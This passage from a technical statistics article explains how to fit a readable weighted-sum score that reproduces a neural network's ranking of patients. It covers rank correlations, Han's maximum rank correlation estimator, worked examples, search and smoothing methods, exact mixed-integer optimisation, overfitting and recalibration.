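The two differ in what they charge for a mistake. A case's rank in the weighted sum is 1 plus the number of cases it outscores. The sum of the products $R(z_i)R(s_i)$ therefore contains one term for each pair, which is the larger of the pair's two network ranks if the weighted sum orders the pair correctly and the smaller if it doesn't. Without ties, it follows that

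$$\tau = 1-\frac{4}{n(n-1)}\sum_{\text{reversed pairs}}1,\qquad \rho = 1-\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}\sum_{\text{reversed pairs}}|R(z_i)-R(z_j)|$$

Tau counts every reversed pair equally, while rho weights each one by the number of places between the two cases in the network's ranking. Putting the bottom patient above the top one therefore lowers rho far more than swapping two neighbours.

### What the order leaves open

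Doubling every weight or adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. The ranking can therefore determine only the direction of the weights (their signs and ratios to one another), not their overall scale or the intercept. Donohue, Gamst and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regression of ranked responses when raw responses are censored* that the direction is still enough to compare the relative importance of the features and to predict ranks.

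To report one set of weights, an analyst has to fix the scale by convention. Weights that sum to 1 are easy to read, but this scaling fails if the original weights sum to zero or less. Balabdaoui and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares sum to 1, which works unless all the weights are zero. Econometricians often set the first weight to 1 and estimate the others relative to it. This assumes that the first feature raises the output, and the other estimates become unstable if the first feature's true weight is close to zero.

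The objective is also a step function of the weights. Rho and tau change only when $w$ crosses a boundary $w^\top(x_i-x_j)=0$, where cases $i$ and $j$ tie and then switch order. Between boundaries the gradient is zero, so ordinary gradient methods don't work, and finding the best weights takes other search algorithms. On finite data, a range of weights can also be equally good.

### Six cases worked through

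This example uses two features and six cases, written as $(x_1,x_2)$: A(0, 0), B(0, 1), C(1, 0), D(1, 1), E(3, 0) and F(0, 7). The network's logit is $3(2x_1+x_2-2.5)$.

| Case | Logit | Probability | Rank | Score with weights $w_1$ and $1-w_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7.5 | 0.0006 | 1 | $0$ |
| B | −4.5 | 0.0110 | 2 | $1-w_1$ |
| C | −1.5 | 0.1824 | 3 | $w_1$ |
| D | 1.5 | 0.8176 | 4 | $1$ |
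| E | 10.5 | 0.99997 | 5 | $3w_1$ |
| F | 13.5 | 0.999999 | 6 | $7(1-w_1)$ |

With both weights positive, the score always puts A lowest and C below D. The network's order also requires B below C, which needs $w_1>0.5$. It requires D below E, which needs $w_1>1/3$, and E below F, which needs $3w_1<7(1-w_1)$, or $w_1<0.7$. Every $w_1$ between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore reproduces the network's order exactly. Outside that range the order changes at four further points:

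| $w_1$ | Order, lowest to highest | rho | tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | A C E B D F | 0.714 | 0.600 |
| 0.25 to 0.333 | A C B E D F | 0.886 | 0.733 |
| 0.333 to 0.5 | A C B D E F | 0.943 | 0.867 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | A B C D E F | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 to 0.857 | A B C D F E | 0.943 | 0.867 |
| 0.857 to 0.875 | A B C F D E | 0.829 | 0.733 |
| 0.875 to 1 | A B F C D E | 0.657 | 0.600 |

At $w_1=0.9$, for example, the scores are 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1, 2.7 and 0.7. F drops from sixth place to third, while C, D and E each move up one. The squared rank differences add up to $9+1+1+1=12$, so $\rho=1-72/210=0.657$. At $w_1=0.4$ only B and C swap, and at $w_1=0.8$ only E and F do, so both weights give $\rho=1-12/210=0.943$.

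The first and last rows have the same tau because each has three reversed pairs. Rho is lower in the last row because its reversed pairs are a total of six places apart in the network's ranking, compared with five in the first row. In the last row, F falls below C, D and E, which the network ranks three, two and one places below F. The reversed pairs in the first row are one, three and one places apart.

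Least squares on the logits recovers the 2 to 1 ratio exactly, since the logit is itself a weighted sum. When the weights are scaled to sum to 1, as in the table, $w_1$ is 0.667, inside the perfect range. Least squares on the probabilities gives weights of about 0.362 and 0.151, so $w_1$ is 0.706 on the same scale, just outside that range. Before the constant is added, E scores $3\times0.362=1.09$ and F scores $7\times0.151=1.06$. This wrongly puts E above F, and rho is 0.943. The probabilities of E and F differ by less than 0.00003, so their order has almost no effect on the squared error.

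Capping the logits at the values for probabilities of 0.1% and 99.9% is sensible when fitting to values, but it has the same effect here. E and F then have the same target, the fitted weights are 4.55 and 1.90, and E again ranks above F.

Adding more cases narrows the range of $w_1$ that reproduces the network's ranking perfectly. For example, a seventh case at (0, 2.5) has an index $2x_1+x_2$ of 2.5, so the network ranks it between C and D. The weighted sum ranks it below D only if $2.5(1-w_1)<1$, or $w_1>0.6$, which shrinks the range to between 0.6 and 0.7.

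A real search can hide this kind of tie. *Exact Computation of Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* (Shin and Todorov, 2021) gives an example with four cases, one labelled 1 and three labelled 0. The first weight is fixed at 1, and the second can be anywhere from $-5$ to 5. Any second weight above 1 puts the positive case above two of the three negatives, and no weight puts it above all three. The paper's exact algorithm returns a second weight of 5. Someone who saw only this answer might conclude that the second feature counts five times as much as the first, but 1.1 would do equally well, and 5 is just the edge of the permitted range. It is better to report the full range of second weights that do equally well.

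### Han's maximum rank correlation estimator

Econometricians reached the same objective from another direction. They wanted to estimate the weights behind an outcome without having to assume the shape of the curve that connects the two. Han (1987), in *Non-parametric analysis of a generalized regression model. The maximum rank correlation estimator*, assumed that each outcome arises as

$$Y = D\big(F(x^\top\beta_0,\ \varepsilon)\big)$$

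where $\beta_0$ holds the true weights and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, independent of the features. $F$ increases strictly in both arguments, and $D$ never decreases and isn't constant. Nothing else about $D$, $F$ or the noise needs to be known. The model includes yes-or-no outcomes, for which $D$ is a cut-off, and it also includes any single-index network whose curve is increasing, in which case there is no noise.

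The estimator is the $\beta$ that maximises

$$H(\beta)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf 1\{Y_i>Y_j\}\,\mathbf 1\{x_i^\top\beta>x_j^\top\beta\}$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the pairs that the outcome and the score order alike. Without ties $\tau=4H-1$, so maximising $H$ and maximising Kendall's tau come to the same thing.

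If one case has a higher true index than another, $x_1^\top\beta_0>x_2^\top\beta_0$, it is at least as likely to have the higher outcome, despite the noise. Ranking it higher therefore matches the order of the outcomes at least as often as ranking it lower. Because $\beta_0$ ranks every pair this way, no other weights can match the outcomes more often on average. As the number of cases grows, the average agreement over the sample approaches its expected value, so the estimator converges to $\beta_0$, up to scale, provided that no other direction does equally well. Subbotin (2008), in *Essays on the Econometric Theory of Rank Regressions*, identifies the weights by assuming the converse, that the case more likely to have the higher outcome must have the higher index.

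That proviso is a condition on the features. If both features are yes-or-no and the network's index is $2x_1+x_2$, any weights with $w_1>w_2>0$ rank the four possible kinds of patient correctly, and more patients would add no new comparisons. Fan, Han and colleagues (2019), in *On Rank Estimators in Increasing Dimensions*, therefore assume that at least one feature has a continuous distribution covering the whole number line, whatever the values of the other features. In practice, blood pressure comes close enough to meeting this condition, but a checklist of symptoms doesn't.

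Shin and Todorov note that when every feature is discrete, the method still narrows the weights to a set that contains the true ones. The wide range of possible weights then doesn't harm the ranking of patients, but it makes the features' relative weights partly arbitrary. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) shows that several estimators related to Han's method behave in a fundamentally different way when all features are discrete, and proposes an estimator that works with the whole set of solutions. Han's method itself isn't among its examples, but they give reason to doubt that the usual theory applies to a checklist.

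Han's estimator requires this condition, but it doesn't require the features to be elliptically distributed. When $x_1$ was $-1$ or 1 and $x_2$ was normal, least squares gave $x_1$ a weight of 4 and $x_2$ a weight of 6 for a network computing $(x_1+x_2)^3$. Maximising tau recovers equal weights as the number of cases grows, because $x_2$ varies continuously and some pairs of cases fall close to every possible boundary.

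### How fast the weights settle

Sherman (1993), in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator*, proved that the error of Han's estimator shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and is approximately normal in large samples. Quadrupling the number of cases therefore halves the error, as in ordinary regression. This is surprising because the estimator maximizes a step function, and the usual proofs need an objective with derivatives.

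Fan and colleagues explain why it works. When one fixed case is compared with a partner drawn at random from the population, the chance that the score orders the two correctly changes smoothly with the weights, even though the result of each single comparison changes in jumps. $H$ is closely approximated by an average of these smooth functions, one for each case, and the remainder, which is not smooth, becomes negligible as $n$ grows.

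Sherman's theorem is about noisy outcomes. If a network is exactly a single-index model, its outputs have no noise and the perfect range shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to $1/n^2$, because $n$ cases give about $n^2/2$ comparisons, any of which can narrow it.

Fan and colleagues show that the error in the fitted weights grows with the square root of the number of features, and that no method can do better. But in their simulations the normal approximation quickly got worse as features were added, so confidence intervals based on it can be misleading. Subbotin proved that resampling the cases and refitting gives valid standard errors for a rank estimator, without the tuning settings that variance formulas require. The bound on the error of confidence intervals built this way shrinks slowly, at close to $n^{-1/6}$, and at that rate, halving it takes 64 times as many cases.

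### The Spearman version and its relatives

Cavanagh and Sherman (1998), in *Rank estimators for monotonic index models*, proposed a broader family of estimators, which maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n M(Y_i)\,R(x_i^\top\beta)$$

where $M$ is either a fixed increasing function or the rank. With the rank, the sum rises and falls with Spearman's rho. Donohue and colleagues call this version "Spearmax" and show that it is also least squares on ranks. The sum of squared differences $(R(Y_i)-R(x_i^\top\beta))^2$ expands into the squares of the ranks, which are the same for all weights without ties, minus twice the sum of products. Minimising the squares therefore maximises the products.

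The required assumptions vary slightly with $M$. The rank version works under Han's model. With $M(Y)=Y$, the expected outcome must never decrease as the index rises, but the spread of the noise may vary between cases. Cavanagh and Sherman proved the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate for their estimators.

By the same argument as for rho, a reversed pair costs $M(Y_i)-M(Y_j)$. For the six cases, with the network's output as $Y$, the choice of $M$ makes a large difference:

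| Reversed pair | Kendall | Spearman | $M$ = probability | $M$ = logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 0.171 | 3 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 0.635 | 3 |
| E and F | 1 | 1 | 0.00003 | 3 |
| C and F | 1 | 3 | 0.818 | 15 |

Kendall and Spearman penalize swapping E and F, who are both almost certainly ill, as much as swapping C at 18% with D at 82%. This is right for copying the network's ranking, but the order of E and F hardly matters to someone who wants to find the ill patients.

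AUC gives a reason to prefer probabilities in that second case. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves*, show that on 0-or-1 labels Han's estimator is exactly the one that maximises AUC. They also write the AUC to expect when the true probabilities $p_i$ are known. Up to a constant, a pair adds $p_i(1-p_j)$ when the score puts $i$ above $j$, which is the chance that $i$ is ill and $j$ is healthy. Reversing the pair replaces this with $p_j(1-p_i)$, and the difference is

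$$p_i(1-p_j)-p_j(1-p_i)=p_i-p_j$$

This is the penalty in the probability column. If the network's probabilities are correct, maximising $\sum_i p_i R(w^\top x_i)$ gives the weights with the best expected AUC on the true outcomes. However, the fit once again depends on the values of the probabilities, so some increasing transformations of the output change it. The mislabelled records from earlier don't change the fit, because they multiply every gap in probability by 0.85.

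### When no weighted sum has the network's order

If the network is an increasing single-index model, all these objectives have the same best direction in a large sample, and it reproduces the network's order exactly. Most networks aren't, and the theory then has no true weights to recover. Feng and colleagues define the target in that situation as

$$\beta^*=\arg\max_\beta\ E\big[\mathbf 1\{X_i^\top\beta>X_j^\top\beta\}\,\mathbf 1\{Y_i>Y_j\}\big]$$

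with the scale fixed and the average taken over random pairs of cases from the population. This is the best ordering that a weighted sum can achieve, in Kendall's sense, and they show that the estimator still converges to it at Sherman's rate if the maximum is unique. Changing $M$ can now change the target. So can changing the population, because $\beta^*$ is a compromise among the pairs of patients who happen to occur.

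The compromise can be abrupt. The made-up network from earlier has the logit $\max(0,x_1+x_2)-2\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, where $x_1$ is blood pressure and $x_2$ is age. Suppose a clinic's patients form two tight clusters, one around $(1,2)$ and one around $(2,1)$, each with the same small random scatter in every direction. The network ranks patients by $x_1+x_2$ within the first cluster and by $-x_1+3x_2$ within the second. It ranks the whole first cluster above the second, because the logits are near 3 in the first and near 1 in the second. Any weights that favour age over blood pressure also rank the first cluster above the second.

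Only the pairs within a cluster are left to consider. If the weights are at an angle $\theta$ to a cluster's own direction, they put a share $\theta/180°$ of its pairs in the wrong order. The directions $(1,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ are 63.4° apart. Turning the weights one degree from the first towards the second raises the share of the first cluster's pairs in the wrong order by 1/180 and lowers the second cluster's share by the same amount. The larger cluster has more pairs, so the best weights point exactly in its direction.

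With 60% of patients in the first cluster, the best weights for blood pressure and age are in a ratio of almost exactly 1 to 1, with age slightly larger, and tau is 0.89. With 60% in the second, the ratio is $-1$ to 3. The weight on blood pressure changes sign when the majority changes, even though the network is the same. Least-squares weights would have changed gradually between the two. Real patients rarely form such tidy clusters, and more scatter makes the change less abrupt, but a clinic that adopts another clinic's rank-fitted weights should check them on its own patients.

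Shin and Todorov prove, without assuming a single-index model, that the share of pairs the fitted sum orders correctly in the population approaches the best share any weighted sum could reach. This holds even when there are very many available features, as long as the sum uses only a few of them. The guarantee applies to the quality of the ordering, not to the individual weights.

### Turning the score back into a probability

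A rank-fitted score has no natural units, so a doctor can't tell from a score of 1.8 how likely the disease is. An increasing curve can convert the score to a probability without changing the order of the patients. Balabdaoui and colleagues describe a procedure for single-index models that splits the cases at random, fits the weights on one part, and then fits the curve on the other part with the weights held fixed.

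The logistic curve has two numbers to fit, $a$ and $b$:

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs)}},\qquad b>0$$

Fitting a logistic curve requires few cases, and the curve gives different probabilities to cases with different scores, but its shape may be wrong. In the six-case example, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 with $a=-7.5$ and $b=9$ reproduce the network's probabilities exactly. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 rank the cases equally well, but no values of $a$ and $b$ reproduce those probabilities. Fitting the curve can therefore distinguish between sets of weights that have the same rho.

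Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls, and it chooses the curve with the smallest squared error under that constraint. A simple algorithm finds this curve by sorting the cases by score and starting with each case's own target. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging values this way until no decreases remain.

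For the six cases at $w_1=0.4$, the targets in order of score are 0.001, 0.182, 0.011, 0.818 and two values near 1. The second and third, for C and B, are out of order, so both cases get 0.097. At $w_1=0.8$ only F and E are out of order, and both get 0.99999. The two sets of weights have the same rho and tau, but after recalibration the risks for patients C and B are off by nearly nine percentage points at $w_1=0.4$, while all six risks are almost exactly right at $w_1=0.8$.

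The isotonic curve is a staircase, so patients on the same step are tied, and the data determine its height only at observed scores. Estimating the curve also takes more data than estimating the weights. Balabdaoui and colleagues prove that the curve's error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. The same rate holds when the weights are estimated, provided they converge at least that fast. Rank-fitted weights do so under Sherman's conditions.

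Either curve can be fitted to the network's probabilities or to the patients' true outcomes. Fitting to the probabilities gives the closest copy of the network, including any overconfidence. Fitting to the outcomes can correct the overconfidence, but it requires patients whose outcomes are known.

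## Computing the weights that rank best

Rho and tau are step functions of the weights, so gradient descent, which trains most networks, has no slope to follow. A method that searches beyond the current step can still get stuck at a local maximum, a step that is higher than all its neighbours but much lower than another step further away. Shin and Todorov plotted Han's objective along a straight line between two good sets of weights for the same data and found many such local maxima.

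Most search methods evaluate the objective thousands of times, so the speed of each evaluation matters. Comparing every pair of 10,000 patients takes about 50 million comparisons. Shin and Todorov point to a 1999 algorithm by Abrevaya that cuts the work from order $n^2$ to order $n\log n$. It stores the scores in a binary search tree, a sorted structure that takes about 13 steps to search when it holds 10,000 scores. If patients enter the tree in increasing order of the network's output, each search can count the earlier patients with lower scores, each of whom forms a correctly ordered pair with the new patient. Computing rho only requires sorting the scores, which is also of order $n\log n$.

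### Searching without slopes

The simplest method is to try every set of weights on a grid and keep the best. Suppose any feature that lowers the risk is reversed, so that no weight is negative, and the weights are multiples of 0.1 that sum to 1. With $d$ features there are $\binom{d+9}{10}$ such sets. There are many more if the signs are unknown and only the absolute values of the weights sum to 1.

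| Features | Grid points, no negative weights | Grid points, signs unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 402 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 58,728 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 4,780,008 |

A computer can evaluate 92,378 points in minutes, but the grid is too coarse. With ten features, only one of those points gives every feature a positive weight, 0.1 each. Halving the step to 0.05 raises the number of points to 10 million.

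Random search tries randomly drawn directions instead of a grid, but it also fails as features are added. About one random direction in 130 lies within 10 degrees of the best one with three features, and about one in 50 million with ten. Random draws are more useful for making small changes to weights that are already good.

With two features, the search can be exhaustive. In the six-case example, trying one weight in each of seven intervals was enough. Zhou and Skiena (2023), in *Does it pay to optimize AUC?*, give an algorithm that does this for 0-or-1 labels. It lists the ratio of weights at which each positive case ties with each negative one, sorts the ratios, and goes through them in order, updating the count one pair at a time. Each extra feature multiplies the work by roughly the number of pairs. For 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, there are 2,500 ratios to check with two features,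 about 6 million combinations with three, and about $4\times10^{30}$ with ten. Zhou and Skiena also prove that the problem is NP-complete when the number of features isn't fixed, so no known algorithm is fast on every dataset.

Nelder-Mead is the usual choice when a grid is too large. It keeps one more set of weights than there are free weights (for example, seven sets for six free weights) and treats them as the corners of a shape. At each iteration, it reflects the worst corner through the centre of the others. It goes further in that direction if the result is good, and pulls the corners closer together if it isn't. It uses only the values of the objective, so flat regions do no harm as long as the shape spans several of them. Eventually the shape shrinks into a single flat region, which may be only a local maximum. The standard remedy is to restart from other weights and keep the best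 result.

### Smoothing the comparisons

Another approach is to replace the step function with a smooth one that has useful slopes. Han, Ji and colleagues (2015), in *A Provable Smoothing Approach for High Dimensional Generalized Regression*, whose first author is not the Han of the original estimator, replace each pairwise comparison with an S-shaped curve. With the sigmoid $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the objective becomes

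$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\Big(\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(z_i-z_j)\;w^\top(x_i-x_j)\Big)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. The first weight is fixed at 1, since doubling every weight would otherwise have the same effect as doubling $\alpha$. A steep curve is close to the original step, so the objective is just as hard to maximize. A gentler curve makes this easier, but the maximum is then at the wrong weights.

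The six cases, again with weights $w_1$ and $1-w_1$, show this bias. At $\alpha=1$ the smoothed objective is highest at about $w_1=0.52$, within the range of 0.5 to 0.7 that gives the network's order. At $\alpha=0.5$ it is highest at about 0.29, where rho is only 0.886. A gentle sigmoid is almost a straight line over the range of the scores, so the objective increases with wider gaps between scores as well as with the right order. Case F has a value of 7 on the second feature and produces the widest gaps, so the fit shifts weight to that feature.

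Han and colleagues prove that the error in the objective is at most proportional to $1/\alpha$, and that the resulting bias in the weights is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt\alpha$. The random error grows with $\alpha$, so for a fixed number of features they balance it against the bias by letting $\alpha$ grow as $n^{1/3}$. Their guarantee applies to a local maximum near the true weights, but the search may end at a different one. In practice they choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation.

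They tested the method by using it to predict which of 169 proteins bind to given stretches of DNA, from measurements on 57 cell types. Its predictions were more accurate than LASSO's, but it took much longer to run. They note that LASSO is better when the relationship is linear with Gaussian noise.

*Statistical Inference on Transformation Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2013) avoids choosing $\alpha$ by averaging the objective over random shifts of the weights that are about as large as the estimator's sampling error. This gives each pair its own steepness, which increases with the number of cases. The procedure alternates between estimating the sampling error and maximising the smoothed objective, and it also produces standard errors. In large samples the result is equivalent to Han's estimator. However, the procedure starts by computing Han's estimator, so it still needs a good search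 for that first step.

### Pairwise logistic loss

Smoothing leaves the local maxima in place unless the curve is gentle. A convex loss removes them, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. The best-known example comes from RankNet, a method that Burges and colleagues introduced in 2005 and that Microsoft's Bing went on to use, according to *Deep Neural Network for Learning to Rank Query-Text Pairs* (2018). For a weighted sum, the loss is

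$$\sum_{(i,j):\,z_i>z_j}\log\Big(1+e^{-w^\top(x_i-x_j)}\Big)$$

This is the loss of logistic regression with no constant term, where each case is the difference between two patients' features and every label is 1, so ordinary software can fit it. *Learning to Rank for Selected Configuration Interaction* (2026) uses the same loss in quantum chemistry to train a model that ranks the components of a quantum state by importance.

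The disadvantage is that minimizing the loss doesn't necessarily maximize tau. For a reversed pair, the loss grows almost in proportion to the gap between the scores. Moving a pair's gap from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ corrects its order and lowers the loss by 0.1. Moving a gap from $-5$ to $-4.8$ lowers the loss by 0.2 but leaves the pair in the wrong order. When no weighted sum matches the network, a few badly reversed pairs can therefore determine the weights.

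When some weighted sum matches the network's order exactly, the loss has no minimum, because scaling up that sum's weights always lowers it. Adding a small penalty on the size of the weights gives it a minimum. For the six cases, as the penalty shrinks, the ratio of the weights approaches the network's ratio of 2 to 1.

Each step of the fit needs a term for every pair of patients. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) shows how to add up the terms for each patient first, so that a step takes on the order of $n^2+nd$ operations instead of $n^2d$. With many thousands of patients, it is easier to use a random sample of pairs.

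### Soft ranks

Rho depends on the ranks themselves, so smoothing it requires a smooth version of the rank function. Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, define soft ranks with a setting $\varepsilon$. The idea is easiest to see with two cases whose scores differ by $g$. Their soft ranks are

$$1.5-\frac{g}{2\varepsilon}\quad\text{and}\quad 1.5+\frac{g}{2\varepsilon}$$

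until $g$ reaches $\varepsilon$, after which they are 1 and 2. For longer lists, the algorithm sorts the scores and then merges neighbours in the same way as isotonic regression, so the cost is of order $n\log n$. Gradient descent can then minimise the squared differences between the network's ranks and the soft ranks of the weighted sum.

If $\varepsilon$ is very large, all the soft ranks are close to the average rank. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than every gap between neighbouring scores, the soft ranks equal the ordinary ranks and the slope is zero again. Blondel and colleagues point out that for some models, including a plain weighted sum, changing $\varepsilon$ is equivalent to rescaling the weights. Fitting the weights can therefore also set the degree of smoothing, but the fit may stall if the weights grow too large.

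In their experiment, adding soft ranks to a linear model improved the results on 15 of 21 datasets, made little difference on 4 and worsened them on 2. The task was to rank several labels for each case, so the results are only indirect evidence about ranking patients against each other. *SoDeep* (2019) instead smooths rho by training a separate network to approximate the rank function, which gives the analyst a second approximation to check.

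### The exact method

None of these methods can show that better weights don't exist. Shin and Todorov's method can, because it rewrites the problem as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each pair in which the network ranks case $i$ above case $j$, a variable $d_{ij}$ is 1 if the weighted sum does the same and 0 if it doesn't. The program maximises the sum of the $d_{ij}$, subject to

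$$(d_{ij}-1)M_{ij} \;<\; w^\top(x_i-x_j)\;\le\; d_{ij}M_{ij},\qquad d_{ij}\in\{0,1\}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is slightly more than the largest gap that the permitted weights can produce for that pair. If $d_{ij}=1$, the gap must lie between 0 and $M_{ij}$, so the score puts $i$ above $j$. If $d_{ij}=0$, the gap must be zero or negative. A tie therefore counts as a mistake, and *Direct Learning to Rank and Rerank* (2018) explains that exact methods need this rule. Otherwise, setting every weight to zero would tie all the pairs and look perfect.

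Trying every combination of zeros and ones is impossible for more than a few dozen pairs. Solvers use branch and bound instead:

1. Fix one $d_{ij}$ at 1 in one branch and at 0 in another, then split each branch again on the next variable.
2. In each branch, let the variables that are not yet fixed take any value from 0 to 1. This gives a linear program, which is quick to solve, and no whole-number solution in the branch can beat its optimum.
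3. Discard the branch if this optimum is no better than the best solution so far.
4. If the optimum happens to consist of whole numbers, keep it as a candidate and search that branch no further.

Shin and Todorov illustrate this with the four earlier cases. The positive case has features $(0,2)$, and the negatives have $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0.5,2)$. With the first weight fixed at 1 and the second, $w_2$, between $-5$ and 5, the gaps for the three pairs are $2w_2-1$, $w_2-1$ and $-0.5$. Assigning a zero or a one to each pair gives eight combinations, and each would need its own linear program.

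The solver first sets the variable for the first pair to 1. The linear program returns $w_2=5$, which puts two pairs in the right order and the third in the wrong order. The pair variables are all whole numbers, so this branch is finished. Setting the first variable to 0 instead requires $w_2\le 0.5$. The second pair is then in the wrong order, but the relaxed program can still count it as up to 11/12 of a correct pair. This is less than the 2 correct pairs from the first branch, so the solver discards this second branch, having solved two linear programs instead of eight.

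On larger problems the solver may run out of time, but it still reports a gap, which is a limit on how much better any other weights could be. If the best weights so far order 900 pairs correctly and no remaining branch can exceed 909, the best possible weights order at most 1% more pairs correctly. When the gap reaches zero, the weights found are optimal.

Shin and Todorov compared the method with heuristic searches on data about women's participation in the labour force. They drew 100 women at random from a survey of 753, used seven features, and fixed the weight on the number of young children at $-1$. Of the 100 women, 55 had joined the labour force and 45 had not, which gives 2,475 pairs to order. Dividing the published objective values by 2,475 gives the share of pairs ordered correctly.

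| Method | Seconds | Pairs in the right order | Weight on years of education | Weight on number of older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed integer program | 600 | 85.6% | 0.08 | −0.15 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 2.4 | 85.2% | 0.15 | −0.13 |
| Nelder-Mead from least squares | 0.3 | 83.5% | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Nelder-Mead from random starts | 609 | 81.0% | 9.49 | −1.35 |
| Simulated annealing | 6.4 | 80.7% | 2.12 | 1.70 |
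| Grid search, repeated | 4.6 | 79.6% | 2.93 | −0.38 |

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a random walk that spends more time at better weights, and simulated annealing is one that accepts fewer and fewer steps to worse weights. The mixed integer program found the best weights but stopped at its limit of 600 seconds, so its 85.6% may not be the maximum. The random walk came within half a percentage point of that in under three seconds, but its weight on education was twice as large as the program's. Ten minutes of random restarts did worse than a single start from least squares. One likely reason is that the random starts ranged from $-10$ to 10 for every weight, while the six free weights in the best solution are all smaller than 0.16. Standardised features and a sensible starting point would have helped.

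Network outputs are harder for the exact method than these yes-or-no labels, because nearly every pair of patients has a definite order. A hundred patients give 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 give 499,500. In simulations where about half of the outcomes were tied at zero and the rest were continuous, 100 cases took a median of 6 seconds with two features and over 5 minutes with three. With 400 cases, the solver generally ran out of time, and a heuristic search found better weights in 10% to 20% of comparisons. A clinic could still run the exact method on a sample of 100 patients to check whether its faster search finds weights that rank nearly as well.

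### Overfitting

The search picks the weights that best match the network's ranking of the cases it is given, so agreement on those cases overstates agreement on new ones. For example, a weighted sum of 13 features can put 14 patients in any order if their feature vectors are affinely independent. Tau would then be 1 even if the network's outputs were random numbers.

Zhou and Skiena's exact search shows the effect on real data. They reduced 50 datasets to two or three features, trained on half of each, and compared their search with logistic regression that gave both classes equal total weight. With two features, the exact search had a significantly higher AUC on 17 training sets but on only 11 test sets. With three, it won on 4 training sets and 2 test sets, while logistic regression won on 6 test sets. Part of the difference is that logistic regression penalized large weights and the exact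 search did not. The labels were also noisy, whereas a network's outputs are not, so a proxy should overfit less for the same number of cases. The clinic can also reduce overfitting by running more patients through the network, an option Zhou and Skiena did not have.

Using fewer features also helps. Shin and Todorov add a 0-or-1 variable for each feature that forces its weight to zero when the variable is 0, and allow at most $s$ of them to be 1. The method then chooses the best $s$ of $p$ features, in addition to one feature that is always included. Their result that the ordering approaches the best possible one also comes with a rate: the expected shortfall in the share of correctly ordered pairs is at most of order

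$$\sqrt{\frac{s\,\ln\max(p,n)}{n}}$$

The number of features used, $s$, matters far more than the number available, $p$. With $n = 1{,}000$ cases, doubling $s$ raises the bound by 41%, and so does increasing $p$ from 1,000 to a million. The formula leaves out an unknown constant, and with the numbers in the theorem, the theorem's conditions hold only if $n$ or $p$ exceeds about $10^{50}$. The formula is therefore a guide to how the error scales, but can't be used to calculate how many patients a clinic needs.

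*Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (Shiina, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) also limits the number of questions in a score and allows only small whole-number weights. It maximises a concave lower bound on AUC, and its scores had higher AUC than those from penalised or stepwise regression. Whole-number weights make a score easier to use by hand and make overfitting less likely.

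Cross-validation can set the number of features, the penalty and the steepness $\alpha$. Han and colleagues divide the cases into five parts, fit the weights on four, and compute tau on the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out once, then choose the settings with the highest average tau.

Bootstrap intervals show how reliable the weights are. Each round draws cases with replacement, repeats the whole search, scales the weights in the same way and records them. A feature's interval is the middle 95% of its recorded weights. If each search takes ten minutes, 200 rounds take 33 hours, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the computing time can be prohibitive. A fast search that starts from the original weights makes the time manageable, but it may miss distant solutions and so give intervals that are too narrow. Strongly correlated features tend to have wide intervals, because weight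 can move from one to the other with little effect on the ranking.

### A short procedure

Least squares is a good place to start because it is fast, has no local optima and, as Balabdaoui and colleagues show, often finds the right direction. However, a few extreme logits can distort it. Donohue and colleagues use only the ranks of the outputs. They replace each output with $\Phi^{-1}(R/(n+1))$, where $R$ is its rank among the $n$ cases, and then fit by ordinary least squares. The new value is the one a normal distribution would have at that rank. For the six cases this gives $w_1=0.65$, which is inside the range that reproduces the network's order. Their proof that the method finds the right direction assumes Gaussian features, and their simulations show that the method is sensitive to this assumption.

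The following steps are enough for most small problems:

1. Standardise the features and set aside a third of the cases.
2. On the remaining cases, fit the network's logits by least squares. Fit the normal values of the ranks as well, and start from whichever weights give the higher tau or rho.
3. Refine these weights with Nelder-Mead or small random changes, restarting several times from nearby weights.
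4. Compute tau or rho for the starting weights and the refined weights on the cases set aside.
5. Keep the refined weights only if they agree better with the network on those cases, by more than resampling the cases would produce by chance. Otherwise keep the least-squares weights.

Anyone who repeats steps 3 to 5 with many different settings is also using the cases set aside to choose among those settings. The final measure of agreement should then come from a third group of patients.

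## Whether the teacher improves on fitting the labels directly

A clinic that has patients with known outcomes can fit a weighted sum directly to those outcomes by least squares or logistic regression, almost instantly and without a network. If the clinic just wants an accurate rule that people can read, the network is useful only when it leads to better weights than fitting the outcomes directly. This objection doesn't apply to someone who wants to understand an existing network. It is part of a broader argument that readable models should replace black boxes.

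### How the two fits are related

For squared error, a short calculation gives the exact difference between the two fits. Let $y$ be the label and $f$ the network's probability, so that $f-y$ is the network's error. The least-squares formula is linear in its target, and $f = y + (f-y)$, so

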